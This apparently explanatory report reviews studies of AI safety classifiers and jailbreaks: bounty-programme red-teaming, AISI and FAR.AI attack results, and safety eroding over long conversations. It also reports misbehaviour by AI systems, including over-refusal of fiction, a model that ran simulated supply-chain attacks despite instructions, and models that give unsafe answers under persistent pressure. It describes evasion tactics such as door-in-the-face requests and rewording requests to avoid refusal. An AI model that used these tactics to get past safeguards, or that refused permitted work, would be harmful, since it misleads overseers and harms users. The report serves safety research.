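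The bit is in effect an input classifier inside the model. It classifies the prompt before the model answers, and the training data gave the model only two ways to respond. Safe-completion training also changes the model itself, but its reward depends on the finished answer and allows a partial one. How much a safeguard narrows what the model will say seems to depend more on how the system decides and what it can do afterwards than on whether the safeguard is inside or outside the model.

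### Sameness that comes from training

Critics of chatbots often say that their answers all sound alike. Some researchers attribute this to *alignment training*, the training that makes a model helpful and safe, and it is easy to confuse with the effect of a filter. Let *p*₀ be the distribution of answers before alignment training, *p* the distribution after it, and *q* what the system delivers. Total variation distance (TV) obeys

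TV(p₀, q) ≤ TV(p₀, p) + TV(p, q)

The last term is the classifier's contribution. If a block leads to a notice, resampling or a fallback, this term is at most *b*, the probability of a block. When a student asks for a poem about spring, *b* is almost zero, so a classifier can't be the reason ten poems look alike. For the toxin question, both terms could be large.

The evidence on whether alignment training reduces variety depends on how variety is defined. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* found that models trained on preferences varied their words and sentence structure less, but gave more answers that were both valid and different in meaning, because more of their answers were valid. The low counts of distinct answers in *NoveltyBench* are consistent with a loss of variety, but the benchmark compared models that differ in size and in many other ways.

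Refusal training can reduce variety in meaning even when the wording varies. The Safe Transformer learned its refusals from a list of 12 sentences that all mean the same thing. If it used them equally often, their wording would have an entropy of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, with no variety in meaning. Replacing them with deflections could add some, because one reply might suggest a textbook and another explain the risks, but a model could also learn one stock deflection and repeat it. Yuan and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness, not variety, so their experiment doesn't show whether safe-completion training makes replies more varied.

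### Users prefer a partial answer

*Let Them Down Easy!* tested how people react to these different responses. In the study, 480 participants in the United States each judged eight exchanges, for 3,840 judgments in total. Participants read a question and a harmless or malicious motive for asking it, then saw one of five kinds of response that GPT-4o had written in advance. They rated the response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

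Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections fell between partial compliance and flat refusal. Motive made little difference to the ratings, which depended most on how well the response matched what participants expected.

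Participants were role-playing and saw only one reply per question, so they never had to act on a vague answer or ask for more. Someone who needed the missing detail might feel differently later. The study's definition of partial compliance also requires the reply to look cooperative and contain no explicit refusal. People may prefer such replies partly because they don't notice that the model has withheld anything, and critics had a similar objection to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

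### What refusal counts miss

Suppose the student's question goes to a model 100 times. An older version gives 60 hard refusals and 40 full answers. After retraining, the model gives 10 hard refusals, 60 redirections and 30 full answers, so the student is less likely to get a full answer. The refusal rate has fallen from 60% to 10% if redirections count as engagement, but has risen to 70% if they count as refusals.

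Whether partial refusals count as refusals can also change how models rank. Gondil asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then compared the predictions with what the models did. When partial refusals counted, GPT-5.2 was right 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, the same responses gave GPT-5.2 a score of 56.8% and Llama 79.7%. GPT-5.2's score depended heavily on the definition because it often declined while offering something else.

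Judges also disagree on borderline replies, such as an answer that opens with a warning, so Al Hasan and Biswas put refusals and safe answers into one "safe" category for most of their measures. That works for measuring harm, but it treats a flat refusal and a full, harmless explanation as the same result. Karne's three labels (complied, refused and deflected) keep more of the difference. A measure of useful detail is still needed, because a deflection can be anything from a textbook chapter to a sentence telling the student to consult a professional.

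## What tests with skilled attackers show

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several of its classifier systems and scored their attempts by how much prohibited detail they obtained. These tests measure how much a classifier limits the useful detail a skilled, persistent user can get. Public institutes and independent researchers have also run tests, and some got past the classifiers.

### The first bounty programme

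Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack their 2025 prototype, and estimate that 183 actively participated. They estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why they report "over 3,000" hours. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours, so it may be too high.

The ten prohibited questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading model scored each answer against a *rubric*, a checklist of the key information that an unrestricted model's answers usually contain. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half the unrestricted model's score. Participants could submit a report, learn which answers had succeeded, and try once more. Real attackers without expertise wouldn't get that feedback.

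None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Whether the attackers found a universal jailbreak depends on the standard used. In the 2026 tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it answered at least six of eight questions at half the detail, and some of the nine best reports from 2025 might have met a similar standard. But Sharma and colleagues think the rubric scored the attackers too generously. Some of the best reports relied on very long answers, which earned points because of their length, and the researchers consider many of these answers much less useful than their scores suggest.

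The questions also differed a lot in difficulty. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half the detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest. A classifier can therefore hold back detail much more reliably on one question than on another in the same field.

One reported attack seemed to succeed completely, but this was because a programming error sent the attacker up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

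Sharma and colleagues also used the results to estimate how much help an attacker would get with a process with many steps. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, because the best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. In a simplified version of their model, where every step needs a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which the results for individual questions contradict. It also ignores that an attacker could retry a failed step.

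### How much the classifiers add

The attackers faced a model with both safety training and classifiers. To separate their effects, Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the attackers' queries with different layers of protection.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

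Safety training stopped few of these attacks, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. In Karne's experiment, the guards seemed to add little, because Gemma had already declined most of the requests they blocked. But many of the attackers' queries had probably been worded to avoid a refusal, whereas Karne's requests didn't come from people paid to get past a defence. Even with no protection, only 16% of the attacks succeeded, probably because the attackers had changed their questions so much that the answers no longer contained what the rubric required.

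The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its results show only what a very strict classifier can do. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They tested it with 5,681 automated attempts in styles they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them.

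The model did so badly on its own partly because the researchers had removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model. They also set a lower standard for success than in the bounty programme, since an answer could count as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer. Even so, no single style of attack got answers to all ten questions.

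This result shows that a classifier can stop many attacks without refusing nearly half of ordinary traffic. But the test used a fixed set of attempts. Human attackers, who learn from each blocked attempt and adjust the next one, had not targeted this version.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues report on bounty programmes for four systems, which offered top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 and used eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. They compare the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries because some systems received far more queries than others.

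| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 |
| Final system, with activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 |

Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The attackers said these took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack achieved the same result against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the programme did so against the final system.

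Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. They made about 114 attempts an hour, so software probably sent many of them. Each attempt in this table therefore represents little effort, and a rate per thousand attempts is a poor guide to how long a determined person would need to succeed.

One vulnerability is also too few to estimate the final system's rate precisely. If that system were as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 queries would uncover 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%, assuming discoveries are independent. The three newer systems together had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand, which is less than half the oldest system's rate. The evidence that the newer designs are harder to defeat is therefore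 stronger than the evidence that the final system is the best of them.

Conditions also changed between the tests. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic gave attackers sample questions with their rubrics and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. These changes should have helped the attackers, so they don't explain the lower rates. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, which may have made the test harder or easier. The systems also guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this makes little difference when comparing the first two systems, because robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

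Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. This took substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. The programme therefore missed some attacks, and tests of the final system could have missed some too.

### Poorer answers for attackers who get through

The final system can block detailed answers to prohibited questions very reliably without changing what most users receive. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

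Some attackers who get past a classifier receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two evasive prompting styles.

| Prompting | Score | Share of the lead over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.2% | 100% |
| First evasive style | 32.3% | 15% |
| Second evasive style | 49% | 49% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 49.2 points above that with ordinary prompting, but only 7.3 points above it under the first evasive style. The last column shows what share of the 49.2-point lead the model kept under each style.

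The classifier pushes attackers to ask in a way that makes the model perform worse, even though the model is no worse at science. Attackers get less useful detail, which a count of blocks doesn't measure, and those without expertise may not notice which parts of the answer are wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on this effect. One style reduced the model's ability much more than the other, and the researchers expect attackers can develop new styles that weaken it less. The test also used exam questions, so the loss on real weapons questions may differ.

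Evading safeguards often makes a model's answers worse, but skilled attackers can sometimes avoid this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, works with developers to find weaknesses in their safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models attacked with its universal jailbreaks give prohibited information about as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

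### What AISI found

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the time of that report, which covers models released up to October 2025. But the effort required had grown. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first with a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to develop a new method for the second.

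AISI says that improvements like this came after developers added several layers of protection, including safety training, classifiers such as Anthropic's, and faster fixes for known weaknesses. The comparison can't show how much the classifiers contributed, but it shows that developers can make a prohibited answer much harder to get without making it impossible to get.

AISI usually found it much easier to get prohibited answers on subjects other than biological misuse, partly because a monitoring model may cover only one kind of request. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to defeat, and AISI attributes the differences in protection mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

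Later results are similar. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Hours of expert work are the usual measure of a safeguard's strength, but if software does most of the searching, the next attacker may need much less time than an expert did. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. AISI passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem, so an attack that worked in a test may no longer work.

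AISI ran two of its other 2026 tests with safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do when nothing blocks them, but little about how often classifiers would have stopped them. In one, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In the other, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run.

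### Large differences between companies

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested four leading models in July 2026 with combinations of publicly documented attacks. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts against each model, covering weapons and cybersecurity. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The counts below come from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The costs for Grok and Gemini are for finding one universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's own tools.

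| Model | Found by random search | Found in total | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI says the two models that held up had several independent layers of protection. The test compared whole products, so it can't separate the effect of a classifier from that of the model's training. A classifier also may not be enough to protect a model. Google runs probes on Gemini, though Gemini 3.1 Pro may not have had them when FAR.AI tested it.

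FAR.AI's zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with AISI's record of defeating every system, because FAR.AI left out the more complex and expensive attacks that adapt as they go, while AISI's experts develop new methods for a particular target. FAR.AI also didn't measure how useful the answers would have been to an attacker.

A classifier narrows the answers from one company's product, but a user it blocks can take the same question to another company's model. For anyone who can choose between models, the least protected one therefore matters most. These results suggest that switching would have been easy in July 2026.

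### Strong in some subjects, weak in others

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) covers much more than weapons. Franco used automated attacks to put 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to three Anthropic models. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful. The figures below combine results from the two kinds of attack used on all three models.

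| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Attempts that got a harmful answer | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Harmful answers, cybersecurity only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

Both Fable models did best on subjects that Anthropic's classifiers cover, such as cybersecurity, and much worse on some others. Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 21.7% of attempts about misinformation, and Fable 5.1 to 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation. This is consistent with the classifiers narrowing answers only in the subjects they cover, but differences in the models' training could produce a similar pattern.

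Some of the empty replies may be classifier blocks. Whatever their cause, they explain much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. Against attacks that adapt to the model's refusals, Fable 5 gave a harmful answer in 5.02% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.52%. But Fable 5 replied less often, and among attempts that got a reply, the rates were almost equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8.

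The difference remained with one-off attempts at persuasion. When it replied, Fable 5 gave a harmful answer 0.69% of the time, compared with 3.07% for Opus 4.8 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was tested against a newer attacking model than the other two, which may have raised its rates.

### Harm is not variety

Most of the detailed figures on classifiers under attack come from Anthropic, which built the systems, chose the questions and designed the grading. AISI and FAR.AI have also attacked versions of Anthropic's systems, but unlike Sharma and colleagues, they have not published results that separate the classifiers from the rest of the product.

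The bounty programmes also tested only a narrow situation. Participants asked preset questions about weapons in a chat, and Anthropic had selected them partly for their ethical judgment. People with worse intentions may have more time, more money or different skills. Sharma and colleagues add that participants earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

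The graders have trouble telling general knowledge from instructions someone could act on. The opening of an answer can also mislead a grader. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's answers that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then supplied what the attacker had asked for. A grader who read only the first lines would count many of these as refusals or deflections.

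None of these tests measures how varied the answers are. An attack that gets the same detailed answer every time scores the same on a rubric as one that gets a hundred different answers in equal detail. A successful attack shows that a prohibited answer is still possible, but not how likely it is when a request is worded in an ordinary way.

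## What happens when users persist over a long conversation

After a refusal, a user can send another message in the same conversation, and the next answer may give more, give less, or repeat the refusal. Persistence can help because each message is another chance to get an answer the model gives only occasionally. Each message also adds to the text the model continues from, which can make that answer more or less likely.

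### More attempts at the same odds

Suppose a model fully answers a request 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting the answer at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), although the model is no more likely to answer on the tenth attempt than on the first. If a classifier blocks nine in ten of those answers, again independently, the chance over ten attempts falls to 4.9%. The user would then need about 100 attempts to have a 39% chance.

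However, a classifier's decisions on similar answers are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that recognises the prohibited content every time will block it no matter how often the user asks, while one that misses it every time gives no protection even on the first attempt.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how attack success rises with effort. They tested ten open models, making up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests with three kinds of automated attack that need very different amounts of computing. The kind that needs the most computing also requires the model's weights, which users of commercial models don't have. Another model judged each answer, but no classifier guarded the models being tested, so the results show what those models do alone. The table gives the share of requests on which an attack succeeded within ten attempts.

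| Model | Cheapest attack | Middle | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after learning from example answers | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 90% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 97% | 73% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 83% | 75% | 67% |

Tulu 3 became easier to attack in the later stages of its training. Extra safety training made Qwen3 more resistant to one kind of attack, made little difference against the attack that needs the least computing, and made it more vulnerable to the attack that needs the most. In that version of Qwen3, the computing an attack needed to succeed on half the requests varied about fivefold between subjects.

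Each attempt was a new prompt rather than another message in the same chat, so the study shows the effect of repeated attempts but not of a long conversation.

### How earlier messages affect the next answer

A model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, as Anthropic explains in a post on conversations about suicide and self-harm. This can lead it to keep refusing after a flat refusal, or to concede more after a partial concession.

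Training may make models more likely to give in when users persist. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* points out that most safety training uses short examples with a single harmful prompt. It also suggests that repeating a request makes the user's goal more prominent, until the model's general tendency to help outweighs its caution. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

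Persistence can also affect a classifier that reads the whole conversation. According to OpenAI, a message may seem harmless on its own but be part of a more worrying pattern over a long conversation. The biology student's fifth question about a toxin could therefore get a higher score than the same question asked first. A refused message left in the history can also raise the scores of later messages.

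But a long conversation can also hide a harmful request among harmless text. Kramár and colleagues found this with probes that average their scores over a long prompt. *ALTSTEER* tested a gate that uses a model's activations to determine when to steer its answer. The gate fired on 93.0% of harmful prompts sent alone, and on 89.5% when a harmless exchange on the same topic came first. This small drop helps a user trying to get past the gate, though the test conversations had only two turns.

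A classifier that reads only the latest message avoids both effects. The student's earlier questions can't make it more likely to flag the next one, but it may miss a request that someone has spread over several messages.

### Fifty-one answers to one persistent user

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* followed three open-weight models for much longer than most tests do. Each conversation began with one of two fixed prompts, about specialised medical advice or building a weapon. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the original goal. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every answer safe or unsafe but never blocked one, so this study too shows what the models do without a guard.

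In the shorter of two experiments, the model wrote two answers to the opening prompt, the simulated user wrote two replies to each, and the conversations kept branching this way up to the model's sixth answer. This produced 2,048 complete conversations, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The longer experiment followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and prompt, up to the model's 51st answer.

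| Model and subject | Safe at 1st answer | Safe at 6th | Safe at 51st |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical prompt, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 percentage points between the first answer and the sixth, but only 18 over the next 45 answers. The starting points are less certain than the rest because two first answers and ten seeds give only 20 answers for each figure in the branching experiment. A model that gave an unsafe first answer 10% of the time would still give 20 safe ones in a row about 12% of the time.

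As the conversations went on, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the model's answers kept getting less safe. The user therefore didn't seem to succeed by becoming more aggressive. Earlier concessions may have influenced later answers. The user may also no longer have needed to name the harmful goal, because saying "go on" is enough to pursue it once the conversation is under way. Either way, a classifier that reads only the latest message would have less to detect as the conversation continued.

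The conversations also continued after the first unsafe answer. A model that first gave an unsafe answer on its fourth turn and then stayed on the subject would count as unsafe many times, even if it added nothing new. The figures for late answers therefore don't show that a model that has refused 50 times will probably give an unsafe answer to the next request. The study used only two prompts and one automatic judge, and an increasingly hostile conversation may have affected the judge's labels as well.

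*ADVERSA* (2026) found a different pattern in 15 conversations with Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models. In each conversation, an attacking model pressed the target model over several rounds, and judges scored every round. Four conversations ended in a successful attack, three in the first round and one in the second, so these successes depended mostly on the opening request rather than on gradual erosion. Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate how often either pattern occurs.

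### When one refusal leads to another

A model that refuses at the start of a conversation often keeps refusing. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) tested attacks on six models in seven languages. In 29% of conversations, the model's first answer was a refusal. Only 6.64% of those conversations led to a successful attack within five turns, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. This implies a success rate of about 74% when the first answer wasn't a refusal.

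The paper attributes the gap to the refusal remaining in the context. But a model would probably keep refusing the more alarming requests whatever it had said first. To separate the two explanations, a study has to keep the request the same and change only what comes before it.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models in August. Each conversation included one of 60 questions asking for a critical opinion about a class of real institutions. Some conversations began with that question. In others, the model first received a far more extreme request, which it usually declined. This request was either on an unrelated topic or for a larger version of the same thing. The table shows how often the models answered the question.

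| Model | Asked directly | After an unrelated extreme request | After a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 49.7% |
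| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |

The unrelated request made five models clearly less likely to answer and two, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, clearly more likely. An earlier refusal can therefore narrow or widen a model's own distribution, depending on the model. Asking for less after a refusal worked better than asking directly on four of Anthropic's models, but worse on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

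Even an ordinary factual question that the model answered lowered the later answer rate on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. That effect didn't recur with requests from public refusal tests. Asking for less didn't clearly help with those requests either, on any of the six models Jordan tried. Most of the refused requests sought something usable, such as instructions or code, and a smaller request of that kind still asks for something the model has just declined to give.

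Changing the kind of request worked much better. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that a model had sometimes refused, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. In four attempts at each rewrite, the judges recorded no refusal for 263 of the 265. None of the requests came from the tests' harmful category. A student who gives up on a lab procedure and asks how the toxin works may therefore get a full explanation, but not the practical detail of the procedure.

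Users also report that the same request can fail in one chat and succeed in another. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude, but the latest models are slowly ruining it* (2026), a writer describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. Claude kept refusing even though he repeatedly explained that it was fiction. When he sent the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude wrote the scenario without objecting. Earlier refusals in the first chat may have made later ones more likely, but the difference between the two chats could also be random variation. Nothing in the account suggests that a classifier was involved.

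### Partial help and repetition

Many responses to a persistent user fall between a full answer and a direct refusal. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing model safety, sorts responses into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no response. In one set of results for a strategy that escalates gradually, 28.5% of responses complied fully, 44.1% complied partly, 27.5% refused indirectly and none refused directly.

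When this strategy succeeded, the first full answer came after an average of 5.8 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 7.0 with the other five models. These averages exclude conversations in which the model never complied. A test that stops after three or four turns would miss many of the successes.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* that chatbots repeat themselves more in emotional conversations. They built simulated users from 298 ethically sensitive dialogues. Each user grew more emotional in five stages, from mild confusion to blaming others and then challenging the chatbot directly. The chatbots generally stayed polite and safe in tone, but some replies became shallow or repetitive, some lectured the user, and others weakened limits the chatbot had set earlier. These failures became more likely as the emotion rose, so the same kind of pressure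 can lead a chatbot to repeat itself or to weaken its limits.

A model may also end the conversation. Parisi (2025), in *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*, reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive or harmful conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic described this as an extreme measure for rare cases. The user then gets no more answers in that chat, even if no classifier has fired.

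### Conversations about distress

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but respond less safely after many messages. OpenAI repeated the statement to Gizmodo for *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. In the lawsuit mentioned in the title, a California couple say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son.

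Blocking a reply in a conversation about self-harm can hurt a person in crisis by leaving them without an answer. Anthropic's self-harm classifier on Claude.ai therefore displays a banner with helplines and other sources of human support. The banner leaves the model's answer in place, so this classifier doesn't narrow the answers users receive. The safety of those answers over a long conversation depends on the model.

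In late 2025, Anthropic published tests of how often its models responded appropriately in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It ran the tests without the standing instructions Claude receives in the app, so the results describe the models and not the whole product.

| Model | One message with clear risk | Conversation of several turns | Taking over a troubled conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
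| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

For the last column, Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models, some of which had gone badly, and had the newer model continue them from the middle. The three models perform almost the same on single messages, but Opus 4.1 did far worse than the others over several turns, a weakness that single-message tests would have missed. The columns can't be compared directly, because models also lose points in the longer tests for refusing too much or offering help overbearingly. All three models now have successors, but the results suggest that developers can reduce the weakness through training.

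OpenAI also reports progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which says that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers long chats specifically and reports that safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is relative, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%.

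The 2026 update also carries some context between conversations. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them if a later conversation raises a serious concern. Starting a new chat may therefore no longer clear those earlier signs. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so some probably contain mistakes, which could make the model needlessly cautious with a user. OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but may try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity.

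### With the classifiers switched on

Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, tested the live Claude product with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude showed crisis resources and held firm even when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. The test covered the whole product, so it can't show how much the classifier contributed. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because Claude often misjudges whether to inform, listen or refer them to someone else.

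Jordan's tests also ran with the companies' classifiers on, but the questions about institutions rarely triggered them. Only one missing verdict in 16,200 conversations came from a classifier block. Classifiers fired much more often in a preliminary test, in which Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests to six of the models, once each. Opus 5's classifier blocked 794 prompts, and the model itself refused 790. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks, and the prompt classifiers blocked no requests to Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

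About half the time Opus 5 declined one of these prompts, a classifier had made the decision, so a user who argued with the refusal would have been arguing with the wrong system. Jordan says only the model's own refusals can respond to the conversation, and left the classifier blocks out of the analysis. But the classifiers Anthropic has described read earlier messages, so a user's explanation could lower the score, or raise it by adding more alarming words, though Jordan didn't test this.

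The paid attackers in Anthropic's bounty programmes also faced working classifiers, and some escalated over many turns. Anthropic published counts of successful attacks, hours and queries, but not how the answers changed from one turn to the next.

A classifier could matter more as a conversation gets longer. On the medical prompt, 15% of Gemma's answers were unsafe at the first turn and 85% at the 51st. If a classifier caught 90% of unsafe answers at both points, it would remove about 14 of every 100 answers at the first turn and 77 at the 51st. Unsafe answers that reached the user would still rise from 1.5% to 8.5% of all answers. If the catch rate fell to 70% by the 51st turn, they would rise to 25.5%.

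No published study appears to have measured how a classifier's catch rate changes over a long conversation. To measure this, researchers would have to run the same conversations with the classifier on and off, and record at every turn whether the user got a block, a refusal, a deflection, partial help or a full answer. They would also need to record which model answered, because after a block, sticky routing can keep the rest of the conversation on a weaker model.

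## What blocking costs people with legitimate requests

A classifier that stops attackers also stops some people who mean no harm. Developers report that their classifiers rarely fire on average, but their averages count different things, and people in a few fields get most of the blocks.

### What the published rates count

Anthropic has published three rates that look comparable.

| Published rate | What it counts | Subjects covered |
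|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percentage points (2025) | Rise in the share of requests refused | Chemical weapons |
| 0.05% (December 2025) | Queries flagged in a month-long trial that blocked nothing | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Under 5% (June 2026) | Fable 5 sessions with at least one fallback | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation |

The 2025 figure leaves out blocks on requests the model would have refused anyway, so that system must have blocked at least 0.38% of requests, and probably more. The December figure counts every flag, so the improvement is, if anything, larger than it looks.

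Most of the drop from 0.38% probably came from retraining and a different threshold rather than from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older pair of classifiers and set their thresholds on WildChat, the pair flagged 0.073% of live traffic. The final system flagged 0.050%, slightly more than the 0.036% flagged by the cascade that came before it.

Some of the 0.05% of queries that were flagged presumably came from people who did want help with weapons, but Anthropic hasn't published how many. The share of all queries that were harmless and still flagged could therefore be anything up to 0.05%.

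A rate per session is harder to compare with a rate per query, because a longer session gives a classifier more chances to fire. If flags are independent, a classifier that flags 0.05% of queries will affect 4.9% of 100-query sessions, but it would have to flag about 0.5% of queries to affect the same share of ten-query sessions. Anthropic gave no average session length with its June figure, so nobody outside the company can convert it into a rate per query. Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects than the weapons classifiers did, but the two percentages don't show that they fired a hundred times as often.

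### A low average can hide a high local rate

Suppose a classifier blocks 0.05% of queries, all of them from one field that accounts for 0.5% of queries. Out of a million queries, 5,000 would come from that field and 500 of those would be blocked, or one in ten. These figures are hypothetical, and in practice some of the blocked queries would come from other fields.

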